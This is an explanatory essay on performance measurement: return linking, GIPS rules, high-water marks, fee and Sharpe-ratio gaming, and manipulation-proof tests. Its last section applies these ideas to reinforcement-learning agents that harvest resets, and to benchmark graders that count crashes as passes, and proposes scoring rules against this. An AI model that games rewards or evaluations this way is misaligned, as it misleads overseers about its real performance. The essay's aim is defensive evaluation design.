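The values in the middle cancel, so the product telescopes, as the shaping rewards did. The result is the same whether the analyst cuts the record by day, by month or at irregular dates. A sum of percentages can change with the cuts. If an account goes from 100 to 150 to 90, cutting the record at 150 gives +50 and −40 per cent, which add up to +10 per cent, although the account lost 10 per cent overall.

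Now suppose a deposit F arrives when the fund is worth B. The next period starts from B + F, so cutting the record at the deposit gives

(B / V₀) × (V / (B + F)) = (V / V₀) × (B / (B + F))

where V is the final value. On the right, the first factor is the raw growth of the balance, which is 6 in the example. The second takes out the jump caused by the deposit, and is 150 / 1,000 = 0.15. Their product is 0.9, the linked result. For a withdrawal, F is negative and the second factor is above 1. Each further flow adds one more factor of the same kind.

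Dividing the fund into units gives the same answer with less algebra. Sieff (1966) proposed a unit method in *Measuring Investment Performance* for comparing funds regardless of their money flows. If the account starts as 10 units worth 10 each, a unit is worth 15 when the account reaches 150, so the client's 850 buys about 56.7 new units. The deposit adds units without changing their price. When the fund falls to 600, each of the 66.7 units is worth 9, a loss of 10 per cent from the starting price of 10.

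*Axiomatic Characterization of the Time-Weighted Rate of Return* proved that the time-weighted return is the only "well-behaved" rate that contributions and withdrawals do not influence. A measure that ignores flows must give this account the same return as it would have had if the client had never added the 850. Without that deposit, the account would have gone from 100 to 90, so the return must be −10 per cent.

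Linking removes only the arithmetic effect of a deposit or withdrawal. If a large withdrawal forces the manager to sell assets at a bad price, or a large deposit is hard to invest well, the period returns change, and so does the linked return.

### When the fund's value is uncertain

Exact linking requires the fund's value at the moment of every flow, and an error in that value can do lasting damage. Suppose the manager values the example fund at 170 instead of 150 when the deposit arrives. The linked return becomes

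(170 / 100) × (600 / 1,020) − 1 = 0

and the 10 per cent loss has disappeared. Without the deposit, the same error would have cancelled, since (170 / 100) × (90 / 170) is still 0.9. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020), the official commentary on the industry's reporting standards, gives the same warning: compounding does not automatically correct pricing errors when there are external flows.

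Where valuations are missing, firms approximate. The most common formula is the Modified Dietz method, which divides the gain by the average capital:

return = (final value − initial value − net flows) / (initial value + Σ weight × flow)

The weight is the share of the period left after the flow. In the handbook's example, a portfolio starts June at $100,000. The client withdraws $2,000 on 6 June and deposits $20,000 on 11 June, and the portfolio ends the month at $135,000. The gain is $17,000 and the average capital is

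100,000 − 0.8 × 2,000 + 0.633 × 20,000 ≈ 111,067

for a return of 15.31 per cent. If the firm also values the portfolio on 11 June, at $125,000 including the deposit, it can calculate a return of 7.06 per cent up to that date and 8.00 per cent after it. These link to 15.63 per cent.

The gap is small because the flows are small. The formula is much less accurate for the account that received 850. If the deposit comes halfway through, the formula gives −350 / 525, or −67 per cent, when the linked return is −10 per cent. If the deposit comes nine tenths of the way through, it gives −350 / 185, a loss of 189 per cent, which is impossible for an account that still holds 600. The handbook notes that the estimate is least accurate when large flows coincide with volatile markets.

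Over a single long period, Modified Dietz is a money-weighted return. The Spaulding Group's *What are some of the proposed major changes* explains that firms turn it into an approximate time-weighted return by calculating it for each month and linking the results. Deposits and withdrawals can distort the return less over shorter periods.

An approximate return also depends on where the firm divides the record, and managers can exploit this. A firm that could decide afterwards whether to value the portfolio on 11 June could do so to report 15.63 per cent instead of 15.31, and skip the valuation in a month when it would lower the result. CFA Institute therefore requires firms to define in advance what counts as a large flow. If the threshold is 5 per cent of the portfolio, the firm must value the portfolio at every flow of that size or more and must not do so for smaller ones. It may not set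 a high threshold just to avoid valuations, or base the threshold on how much a flow changes the return. Firms that value their portfolios every day do not have this choice.

### How linking became the standard

Peter Dietz's book *Pension Funds: Measuring Investment Performance* appeared in 1966. His original formula treated every deposit or withdrawal as if it occurred at the midpoint of the period. In *Pension Funds*, a review of the book from that March, Williamson (1966) wrote that the method rested on "rather critical assumptions" and that research at Dartmouth's business school cast doubt on them. Two years later, in *Measurement of Investment Performance*, Levy (1968) still listed how to separate a manager's results from contributions and withdrawals as a question to be resolved.

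The Bank Administration Institute (BAI), an American banking body, published a report on calculating returns in 1968. The Spaulding Group's *When the labels don’t matter; e.g., time-weighting* (2017) describes its three methods. The exact method values the fund at every deposit or withdrawal. The second calculates an internal rate of return for each month or quarter and combines the results. The third uses statistical regression, and nobody adopted it. The report also introduced the term "time-weighted", because it averaged the rates for the separate periods and weighted each rate by the length of its period.

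The Spaulding Group, a consultancy that specialises in performance measurement, says in this post and in *A bit of trivia* (2016) that the BAI did not link returns geometrically and that nobody uses its averaging today. That makes the break sound larger than it was, judging by an example from the report that Barnet Berin discussed in The Actuary (1971). Two funds start the year with $1 million each. Both earn a continuously compounded annual rate of 1 per cent for six months and 29 per cent for the next six, but only fund B receives another $1 million at mid-year. The money-weighted rate is 15 per cent for fund A and about 19.5 per cent for fund B, although both managers invested equally well. The BAI's time-weighted rate is the same for both:

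½ × 1% + ½ × 29% = 15%

With continuous compounding, a rate of r over a time t multiplies the money by e^(rt). The linked growth factor is therefore

e^0.005 × e^0.145 = e^0.15 ≈ 1.162

Averaging the continuous rates is thus the same calculation as linking the growth factors. Berin's suggestion to price both funds in units also gives 16.2 per cent. The two half-years correspond to ordinary annual rates of 1.0 and 33.6 per cent, and averaging those would have given the wrong answer, 17.3 per cent.

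INREV's *Geometrically linked TWR* (2020), a glossary entry for property investors, still uses the older method's wording and describes the period returns as "averaged", but its formula multiplies them.

Geometric linking became a requirement before the global standards existed. In 1993, the Association for Investment Management and Research, now CFA Institute, published its *Performance Presentation Standards*, a voluntary code for American managers. By 1998, Clarfeld reported, the association required managers to value portfolios at least quarterly and link the periodic returns geometrically. The code also introduced composites, which combine all of a firm's accounts with a similar strategy, so that a firm could not advertise only its best account. Callan, an investment consultancy, recalls that some managers' rankings changed and that firms had to revise expensive brochures claiming top-half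 performance.

The first Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) followed in April 1999. The current edition is CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), called the "2020 edition". Since 2001, firms have had to value most accounts in a composite at least monthly, rather than quarterly, and since 2010 they have also had to value them on the date of every large deposit or withdrawal. Shashoua (2026), in *Global Investment Performance Standards*, reports that more than 1,600 organisations claim compliance, including the 25 largest asset managers.

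### Who controls the flows

The standards require managers who do not control deposits and withdrawals to present time-weighted returns and to link the period returns geometrically. According to the handbook, this is because clients usually decide on these flows, and managers should not gain or lose from decisions outside their control. The rules cover how firms report returns, but not how they charge performance fees.

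Some managers do control the flows. A private equity manager, for example, typically collects promises of money from investors and calls in the money after finding something to buy. If the manager in the earlier example had called in the 850 just before the 40 per cent loss, the linked return of −10 per cent would leave out the manager's worst decision, while the money-weighted return of −57 per cent would include it. The standards therefore let firms present money-weighted returns if they control the flows and the fund is closed-end, has a fixed life or a fixed commitment, or invests significantly in assets that are hard to sell.

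The word "may" lets such a firm present either return or both, so two private equity managers with identical results can comply with the standards and publish very different figures. To limit firms' ability to pick the better figure, CFA Institute requires a firm to keep to its choice for each composite or fund, and the handbook allows a change only for a compelling reason. Firms also may not annualise returns for periods of less than a year, so they cannot present a 5 per cent gain in one month as an 80 per cent annual return.

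Another weakness of money-weighted returns is that the equation defining them can have more than one solution when money flows in both directions. Suppose an investor pays 100 into a project, receives 230 a year later and pays 132 in closing costs a year after that. Annual returns of 10 per cent and 20 per cent both satisfy the equation, and the cash flows give no basis for choosing between them.

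Investors may want both measures even if their managers report only one. The Spaulding Group describes a proposal by Stefan Illmer to show them side by side and call the difference the "timing effect". In the example, with the deposit halfway, this effect is −47 percentage points. The Spaulding Group also notes that the GIPS standards recommend that pension funds and other asset owners report the internal rate of return even if they do not control all the flows, because it is the better figure to compare with the return the plan needs.

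### Dividing a linked return among decisions

Even a well-calculated total return does not show which decisions produced it. Dietz's book compared six pension funds over ten years, and Williamson pointed out that one was the worst of the six at choosing shares and at timing its purchases. It was still one of the two best overall because it had put so much of its money into shares. Return attribution is meant to separate such effects by comparing a portfolio with a benchmark, usually a market index, and assigning the difference to particular decisions. There is no agreed way to link these attributed effects across periods.

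Suppose a benchmark gains 5 per cent in each of two periods and a portfolio gains 10 per cent in each. The manager's extra 5 points come from choosing the right industries in the first period and the right companies in the second. Over both periods, the portfolio gains 21 per cent and the benchmark 10.25 per cent, a difference of 10.75 points. The two effects add up to 10 points, and the remaining 0.75 points come from compounding and not from either decision alone.

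| Way of dividing the difference | Industries | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early gain grows at the portfolio's rate | 5 × 1.10 = 5.50 | 5 × 1.05 = 5.25 | 10.75 |
| Early gain grows at the benchmark's rate | 5 × 1.05 = 5.25 | 5 × 1.10 = 5.50 | 10.75 |
| Equal shares | 5.375 | 5.375 | 10.75 |

The first two rows are equally consistent but differ on which decision helped more. David Cariño's logarithmic method gives the equal shares in the last row, because both periods have the same returns. A geometric method avoids the leftover by using ratios. The portfolio beats the benchmark by a factor of 1.10 / 1.05 ≈ 1.048 in each period, and the two factors multiply to exactly 1.21 / 1.1025 ≈ 1.098. The drawback is that the client must think of the manager's advantage as 9.8 per cent of the benchmark's final value instead of the more familiar 10.75 points.

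CFA Institute's draft *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025) acknowledges that firms have many choices in calculating attribution. It recommends that they disclose how often they calculate attribution effects and whether they linked shorter periods to cover a longer one. In *Comments on Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting*, Kniep (2025) supported the guide on behalf of the investment firm William Blair but noted that calculations vary widely across the industry. CFA Institute released the final version in October 2026, according to its *Work in Process* page. The guide is not part of the GIPS standards, so a firm can comply with the standards without following the guide.

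## How fund managers gain from resets, and measures designed to stop it

Linking removes the effect of deposits and withdrawals from a manager's record, but the client still has to decide how much to pay the manager for that record. Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, typically charge a yearly fee of 1 to 2 per cent of assets plus 20 per cent of profits. The manager usually keeps the performance fee even if the profit later disappears. Without a further rule, a fund that repeatedly fell from 100 to 80 and recovered could charge 4 for each recovery, which is 20 per cent of the 20 regained.

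The high-water mark prevents this by allowing a performance fee only on gains above the fund's highest past value. If a fund falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 100, the manager earns no fee. But if the manager closes the fund at 80 and the money moves to a new one, the new mark is 80. If the new fund then rises to 100, the manager takes 20 per cent of the gain, which is 4, and the investor is left with 96. Closing the fund is a reset without a penalty, because the old loss drops out of the next fee calculation, much as unfinished responses drop out when a trainer filters them.

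### What the mark counts

Let M₀ be the starting mark and M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ the marks after each date on which the manager can collect a fee. Ignoring the small effect of the fees on the fund's value, the total fee is

0.2(M₁ − M₀) + 0.2(M₂ − M₁) + … + 0.2(Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁) = 0.2(Mₙ − M₀)

The increases in the high-water mark form a telescoping sum, so the manager cannot earn a second fee by losing money and regaining it. Opening a new fund starts a second sum from a lower mark, so the total across both funds no longer telescopes and the manager can earn a fee for regaining the loss.

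Even within one fund, the total fee depends on the highest recorded value, not the final one. If a fund rises from 100 to 150 and falls back to 100, the manager has charged 10 for no lasting profit. The total also depends on how often the manager collects the fee and updates the mark, a step the industry calls crystallisation. Extra crystallisation dates can raise the highest recorded value but never lower it. Suppose a fund starts the year at 100, stands at 120 in June and ends the year at 100. The manager charges 4 with half-yearly crystallisation and nothing with yearly crystallisation.

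In *Crystallization* (2015), Elaut, Frömmel and Sjödin used simulations and resampled returns to study commodity trading advisers, a type of hedge fund that trades futures. They found that how often these funds crystallised performance fees had a statistically and economically significant effect on total fees. Their sample covered 1,616 funds, most of which calculated performance fees quarterly, according to Cambridge Associates' *Investment Publications Highlights May 2016*. Yearly crystallisation is more common among hedge funds in general. In a survey of 120 managers for *In Concert* (2016), a report by the industry's trade association, AIMA, over 70 per cent crystallised no more than once a year, and 97 per cent used a high-water mark.

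### Fees on profits that did not last

Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2021), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2022 meeting, estimated what investors in 5,917 hedge funds paid between 1995 and 2016. The average contractual performance fee, weighted by assets, was 19.0 per cent. The funds actually collected $113.3 billion on combined profits of $228.2 billion, or 49.6 per cent. The gap builds up as follows:

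| Step | Profits ($bn) | Performance fees ($bn) | Fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits that were not later lost | 410.9 | 78.6 | 19.1% |
| Subtract investors' net losses | 228.2 | 78.6 | 34.5% |
| Add fees on lost profits where the investor withdrew | 228.2 | 97.9 | 42.9% |
| Add fees on lost profits where the fund closed | 228.2 | 110.1 | 48.3% |
| Add fees on lost profits in funds still open | 228.2 | 113.3 | 49.6% |

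In the second row, losses in one fund do not reduce the fees in another. An investor who gains 20 in one fund and loses 20 in another pays a fee of 4 on a combined profit of zero. A firm with two strategies can therefore earn more by selling them as separate funds.

In the table, net losses account for 15 points of the gap. Adding all the fees first and subtracting the losses last would raise that figure to 22 points. In either order, losses elsewhere in the investor's portfolio explain at least half the gap, and fees on profits that later vanished explain the rest.

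An investor whose fund is below its mark can earn back the loss without paying another performance fee. Ben-David and colleagues call this right a fee credit. Investors lost credits worth $24.2 billion when funds closed and $25.6 billion when they withdrew their money, which together equal 44 per cent of all the performance fees they paid. The cost to investors was probably much lower, since many of these funds would never have recovered. Withdrawing did not bring better returns on average, as funds did slightly better after investors took money out than after they put it in.

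From 1995 to the end of 2008, the funds in the sample lost a combined $1.3 billion and collected $51.9 billion in performance fees. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes still earned performance fees of about 0.8 per cent of assets a year. These figures are estimates, because the databases report returns after fees. The researchers assumed that managers refunded fees on profits lost within the same calendar year, so the true fees were probably higher.

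Ben-David and colleagues also estimated an effective rate of 21.8 per cent for 2,957 private equity funds, where the contract rate is also usually 20 per cent. Private equity contracts typically settle the manager's share over the life of the fund, with a clawback that returns fees on profits later lost. But these funds also had far smaller losses, equal to 8 per cent of the profits that lasted, compared with 45 per cent for hedge funds, so the comparison doesn't show how much a clawback alone would achieve. They recommend clawbacks that reach back about seven years, and letting investors offset gains and losses across one firm's funds.

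Funds above their high-water mark closed at a rate of about 3 per cent a quarter or less, while those at least 10 per cent below it closed at 7 to 9 per cent. In *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts*, Chakraborty and Ray (2008) also found that funds needing a 10 per cent gain to reach the mark were twice as likely to close within six months as funds already at it. These rates are consistent with managers closing funds to escape the mark, but they don't prove it, because a fund may also close when its strategy stops working or its clients leave.

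### The case for a softer mark

A manager far below the mark may be unable to pay bonuses for years, even if the staff are now doing well. Chakraborty and Ray describe a fund that was reportedly more than 30 per cent below its mark in August 2007. Its employees were considering leaving, and its investors worried about losing the team and about desperate bets to recover the losses. The fund offered new investors a 10 per cent performance fee and no management fee. The new money started with its own mark, so the staff could earn bonuses on it immediately. This kept the fund open, though it ended the year with a 38 per cent loss.

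New investors should have a new mark because they did not suffer the old loss. The reset is harder to defend when the same investor's money gets a lower one. According to AIMA, investors were finding such resets "less and less acceptable" by 2016. AIMA describes a compromise in which the manager earns a reduced fee during the recovery and keeps to that lower rate for some way beyond the old mark. If a fund has fallen from $100 million to $90 million, the manager might earn 10 per cent of all gains up to $115 million, instead of nothing up to $100 million and 20 per cent after that:

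| Fund recovers to | Ordinary mark | Softer mark |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | $1 million |
| $110 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $115 million | $3 million | $2.5 million |

AIMA presents the $0.5 million saving in the last row as the benefit to investors. Investors save only if the fund rises above $110 million, and one who leaves at $100 million has paid $1 million for the fund's return to its starting value.

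The argument about risk has some support. Chakraborty and Ray found that funds below their high-water mark had more variable returns, and that the further a fund had fallen, the less extra return it earned for the extra risk. In their model, managers and investors were both better off with a management fee of 2.5 per cent and a performance fee of 10 per cent than with the usual 2 and 20. This change would keep the high-water mark but make the manager's income depend less on it.

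### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

Clients also use scores to choose between managers. The most common is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = average return above the safe rate / standard deviation of those returns

The Sharpe ratio can undervalue real skill because the standard deviation treats an unusually large gain as risk. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagined analysts who always know which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. They buy those companies and bet against the others. In data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never lost money over a year and gained about 64 per cent a year in a typical industry. Yet with money spread equally across the industries, its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26, compared with the ratios between 1 and 3 that hypothetical strategies without such foresight often have.

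A manager can therefore raise the ratio by giving up the largest gains. One way is to sell options, contracts in which the seller takes a payment now and pays out if a price moves past a set level. Take a market with three equally likely outcomes, measured in percentage points above the safe rate:

| | Bad year | Middling year | Good year | Average | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
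| Market | −15 | 0 | +45 | 10 | 25.5 | 0.39 |
| Market with options sold | −20 | +10 | +40 | 10 | 24.5 | 0.41 |

Suppose a contract that pays 1 in a bad year costs 1/2, one that pays 1 in a middling year costs 1/3, and one that pays 1 in a good year costs 1/6. Protection against bad years is expensive because everyone wants it. A manager can sell 5 points of return in bad years and 5 in good years for 5/2 + 5/6 = 10/3, which buys exactly 10 extra points in middling years. This raises the Sharpe ratio, although the manager has no skill and the worst loss is larger. Goetzmann and colleagues show that the best fixed strategy of this kind produces regular modest profits and occasional crashes.

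The Sharpe ratio looks even better if the crash has not happened yet. Suppose a manager takes a bet each month that earns 1 per cent with probability 0.99 and loses 99 per cent otherwise. Its expected profit is zero. After two years, 79 per cent of such managers will have gained exactly 1 per cent every month, and because their returns never varied, their Sharpe ratio will be infinite. Goetzmann and colleagues point to Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that in 1998 claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. It appears to have relied partly on selling options that would lose money only in a sharp market fall. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

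A manager can also change the amount of risk in response to the record so far. Suppose a fund normally earns 0.25 per cent a month above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. In the first half of the year it is lucky and averages 2 per cent, with the same standard deviation. If the second half goes as expected, the monthly figures for the whole year are:

| Risk in the second half | Average | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
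|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.13 | 2.18 | 0.52 |
| Cut to a quarter | 1.03 | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.58 |

Cutting risk preserves the lucky record but gives up returns the client wanted. If the first half had averaged only 0.125 per cent, the manager would maximise the ratio by roughly doubling the risk.

### The manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager cannot expect to raise without better information than the market has. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula. For each period t, let

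xₜ = (1 + fund's return) / (1 + safe return)

The score over T periods is then

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) · ln((1/T) · Σ xₜ^(1 − ρ))

where Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ measures aversion to risk. Θ is the yearly premium over the safe rate that would be worth as much to such an investor as the fund's actual returns. As ρ approaches 1, it becomes the average log growth, the quantity that a Kelly bettor maximises. A higher ρ penalises losses more heavily.

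The evaluator can set ρ from a benchmark such as a market index. If r_b is the benchmark's return and r_f the safe return,

ρ = (ln E[1 + r_b] − ln(1 + r_f)) / Var[ln(1 + r_b)]

For the three-outcome market, with a safe return of zero, this gives about 1.9. With ρ = 2 and yearly periods, Θ is the logarithm of the harmonic mean of the growth factors. The market's factors of 0.85, 1 and 1.45 give a Θ of 4.6 per cent. Selling options, which raised the Sharpe ratio, lowers Θ to 4.3 per cent.

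The measure has to produce a single number for ranking and depend on percentage returns alone, so that a fund gains nothing by being large. A manager without special information should not expect to beat the benchmark's score, while one with such information should be able to. Four properties of the formula meet these requirements:

| Property | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| A higher return always raises the score | Throwing away large gains to look steadier |
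| Each further gain adds less than the one before (concavity) | Raising the score through borrowing or risk that the market does not reward |
| Each period contributes separately | Cutting risk after good luck or adding it after bad |
| The contribution is a power of the growth factor | Gaining from trades at market prices, such as selling options |

Because of the third property, a lucky start gives the manager no reason to cut risk. Once the first half of the year is over, its contribution to the sum inside Θ is fixed, so the best choice for the second half doesn't depend on how lucky the fund has been.

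The protection against trades at market prices depends on whether ρ fits the benchmark. Goetzmann and colleagues used values between 2 and 4, and Rácz cites estimates of investors' risk aversion from 0.2 to 10. At ρ = 2, the three-outcome market scores 4.6 per cent, and a fund that keeps half its money in the safe asset scores 3.5. At ρ = 4, the market scores 0.5 and the fund scores 2.2. An evaluator who used 4 here would reward a manager just for keeping half the money in the safe asset.

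Θ also relies on honest valuations. A manager can raise it by smoothing the reported returns, although Rácz writes that smoothing cannot improve it. Suppose a fund loses 10 per cent in one year and gains 20 per cent in the next. If the manager values hard-to-price assets so that the fund reports 3.9 per cent in both years, the final value is the same, but Θ at ρ = 2 rises from 2.8 to 3.8 per cent.

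A more serious weakness is that the score is calculated only from past returns, not from everything that could have happened. The manager who gains 1 per cent a month from the crash bet scores 11.9 per cent a year until the crash comes, whatever the value of ρ. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible records, but most individual records of this bet look excellent.

A related statistic, the doubt ratio, can flag some of these cases:

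doubt ratio = Θ(2) / (Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

Here Θ(2) and Θ(3) are the scores at ρ = 2 and ρ = 3. If a record is suspiciously smooth, changing ρ hardly affects its score, so the denominator is near zero and the ratio is very large. Rácz reports that a 2010 study by Brown and colleagues found extreme ratios, above 150, at 34 of 1,710 hedge funds. Other statistical tests for manipulation flagged about 80 per cent of those 34.

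### A test that allows for hidden crashes

An unskilled manager can imitate almost any good record by selling bets against a rare event. Suppose a fund holds 100 and its manager wants to report 105. The manager finds an event with a probability of 4.76 per cent and sells 105 contracts that each pay 1 if it happens. At a fair price this brings in 5, so the fund now holds 105. The fund keeps all of it if the event does not happen, which has a probability of 95.24 per cent, or 1/1.05. If the event happens, the fund pays out the full 105 and has nothing left.

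Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, generalise this. If a skilled manager beats the benchmark by factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, an unskilled one can produce the same record with a probability of at least

1 / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_T)

An unskilled fund manager can imitate a skilled one by making bets that usually earn a small gain but occasionally wipe out the fund. The chance of sustaining an excess return of 5 per cent a year this way for ten years is 61 per cent. A high-water mark does not deter the imitator, because the fund is either at a new high or worthless and never has a loss to earn back. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks don't solve the problem either, unless clients can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

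The same calculation leads to a test, which Foster and Young, in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, designed for funds that trade options. Let C be the product of the factors by which a fund has beaten its benchmark. Without skill, the expected value of C is at most 1. Since C can never be negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. To reject "no skill" at significance level p, a client should therefore require

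C ≥ 1/p

*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) describes a test of skill that a fund passes at the 5 per cent level only if it has beaten its benchmark twenty-fold. The paper compares this test with the t-test, the standard check of whether an average differs from zero. In one of the paper's schemes, a manager boosts returns by about 0.33 per cent a month with bets that would eventually bankrupt the fund. If the fund survives for 25 years, the t-test shows an advantage of about 4 per cent a year at a very high level of significance. The Markov test gives a p-value of 0.37, which is no evidence of skill.

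When a fund is compared directly with a benchmark, the 5 per cent limit also applies to the highest value C reaches, so a client can check C every month. The limit no longer holds for the highest value if the analyst first corrects for the fund's average correlation with the market. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that doubles its exposure to the American stock market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bets against the market just as heavily until 2010. Its average correlation is zero, so the correction removes nothing. By 1968 the fund has grown 226-fold without any skill, which would look significant at the 0.5 per cent level. Foster and colleagues therefore use only the final value when they make this correction.

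The test's main drawback is that it needs a long record. A manager who reliably beat the benchmark by 4 per cent a year would take 76 years to reach a factor of 20. Foster and colleagues shorten the record needed by calculating what the excess returns would have been with borrowed money, after paying for insurance against a total loss. If the logarithms of returns follow a bell curve, the test with the best amount of borrowing is less than 30 per cent weaker than the t-test at the 1 per cent level. For Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, this method lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.00095.

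*Propose, Don't Judge* (2026) applies a similar test to language-model agents that search for signals to predict investment returns. Each candidate signal starts with a capital of 1, which is bet only on data that arrive after the agent submits the signal. If a signal has no predictive value, its expected capital is at most 1 whenever someone stops the test, provided the decision to stop uses only past data. Choosing when to stop therefore brings no advantage on average.

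Choosing the best of many records can still make luck look like skill. Foster and colleagues note that if Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks, its p-value must be multiplied by 500, giving 0.475. The same applies to a firm that opens 20 funds, closes the failures and advertises the survivor. If the funds are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent or below, the client would have to require a factor of 400 instead of 20 and know about every fund the firm had closed.

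## Aggregation rules that resist reset harvesting, and how to test them

Foster and Young's test protects a client only if the client also knows about the funds a firm has closed. A trainer who scores only finished episodes similarly misses the unfinished ones, and several of the investors' remedies also apply to training. Nobody appears to have published this application, so the rules below are a proposal. Experiments support some of them, while others rest only on arithmetic or the comparison with finance.

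### From fund accounts to training runs

| Investment fund | Learning agent |
|---|---|
| Deposit | Value that a reset hands to the agent |
| Period between two deposits | Episode |
| Closed fund that left the record | Attempt that the trainer dropped |
| High-water mark | Losses that stay on the record after a reset |
| Deposit that the client decides on | Reset that a person orders |
| Deposit that the manager decides on | Reset that the agent causes |

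Under the GIPS standards for investment performance, managers who do not control deposits report a return that excludes the effect of those deposits. By the same logic, an agent's score should reflect the resets it causes but not those that people impose.

The comparison fails in two respects. A fund's assets usually have a market price when a deposit is made, but a half-full shelf or a half-written program has no market price, so the designer has to estimate its value. Most task rewards also add up rather than compound, so multiplying them would be meaningless.

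The usual transfer is therefore a running ledger and not a product of returns. An investor who has paid in 950 and has 600 left has lost 350, and the same subtraction works for an agent:

ledger score = (total reward − value handed back − cost of resets) / N

N is a number of steps the designer fixes in advance. The value handed back is the reward an agent can collect after a reset for work that has already earned points or that the reset did for it. If a reset places a robot just before the last fifth of a 1-point job, the value handed back is 0.8 points, because the reset did the first four-fifths of the work. The cost of resets covers labour and wear.

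For the shelving robot, each reset hands back five points' worth of finished work. It is useful to add a third policy, which never resets and keeps shelving one new item per step. Leaving labour aside, the totals over 33 steps are:

| | Never reset | Stay | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Points | 36 | 39 | 55 |
| Value handed back | 0 | 15 | 55 |
| Ledger total | 36 | 24 | 0 |

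For a designer who wants full shelves, the raw points rank the three policies in exactly the wrong order.

### The rules in order of use

| Rule | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Score a fixed budget of steps across resets | Indirect, from experiments that vary the budget or count reward across resets |
| Count every attempt started | Direct, from training runs with language models |
| Subtract the value a reset hands back | A theorem about potentials, and experiments with reset costs |
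| Carry losses past a reset | None in training |
| Keep an attempt's weight independent of its segments | Arithmetic |
| Use growth rates only for quantities that carry over | Small experiments, mainly with a coin toss |

A fixed budget comes first because every other figure depends on it. All policies get the same number of steps, and the count continues through resets, so a reset uses up time that the agent could have spent working. The budget has to cover several cycles, because Stay and Harvest would look identical with only two steps.

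The drawback is that the ranking can depend on the budget. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tested this within single attempts, by limiting the number of turns. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder-MT, a programming benchmark with at most ten turns. Each figure is the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries:

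| Training | A quarter of the turns | All the turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| GRPO with the full budget | 29.2 | 59.0 |
| GRPO with varied budgets | 38.1 | 61.2 |

Ordinary training improved the model's results when it had all its turns but worsened them when it had few. To fix this, BudgetMix draws a random turn budget for each group of attempts, between a tenth of the full number and all of it. It tells the model how many turns remain and gives no reward to an attempt that runs out of turns before finishing. A designer who doesn't know how much time the finished agent will have should therefore compare policies at several budgets.

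Counting every attempt started is the best-supported rule, since language models trained only on their finished responses left more responses unfinished. The same principle applies to evaluation. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking whether agents earned their benchmark scores honestly, requires that a crash, a timeout or a malformed output never count as a pass. The paper also examines six standard ways of isolating an agent from the program that grades it, and none of them prevented such failures from counting as passes.

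This rule can lower an agent's score because a server broke. A trainer can rerun attempts that failed for outside reasons, but should rely on logs that the agent cannot edit and decide beforehand which failures qualify. Investment firms must do the same for large deposits, deciding in advance which ones count as large.

If the value that a reset hands back is subtracted from the reward, an agent gains nothing by repeating old work, because the rewards for each loop sum to zero. It is difficult to list everything a reset hands back. Zheng and colleagues use the term "reset contamination" for cases where an agent can see state from an earlier run, or a grader relies on it. Before deciding how much to subtract, a designer should compare the environment just after a reset with a fresh copy and look for anything that survived.

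When losses carry forward, a bad episode still counts after the next one begins. Suppose an agent alternates between gaining 10 points and losing 10. If the trainer raises every negative episode score to zero, the agent averages 5 points per episode for no lasting gain. Under the ledger, which carries the losses forward, it averages zero.

A literal high-water mark would be a poor choice because it would reward gains that the agent later lost and give an agent far below its mark little to learn from. In a ledger, an old loss lowers the total by the same amount whatever the agent does next, so the agent has no more reason to gamble after a loss than before it.

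Score floors have legitimate uses. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, gives zero to any attempt that makes several tool calls in one round. It then raises negative scores of valid attempts to zero, so that an agent cannot score higher by breaking the rule than by following it. A designer who wants to keep negative scores could instead score violations below the worst valid attempt.

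How a trainer divides an attempt into segments should not change how strongly the attempt affects the update. *Long-MDR* averages over the model's tokens within each attempt and then over attempts, so cutting an attempt into more segments changes nothing as long as the trainer still averages over all its tokens together. But like any rule that gives every attempt equal weight, this one weakens the correction for an early mistake that leads to a long failure. Dividing every attempt's total by the same constant, such as the maximum length, avoids this but makes updates noisier.

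A growth rate is a suitable score only for tasks where one episode's result determines how much the next can earn, as with an account balance. A trading agent's score should be the log growth of its balance between deposits, so that a deposit does not count as a gain. An agent that manages money and also answers questions needs two scores, and the designer has to decide how to weigh them.

### Four tests

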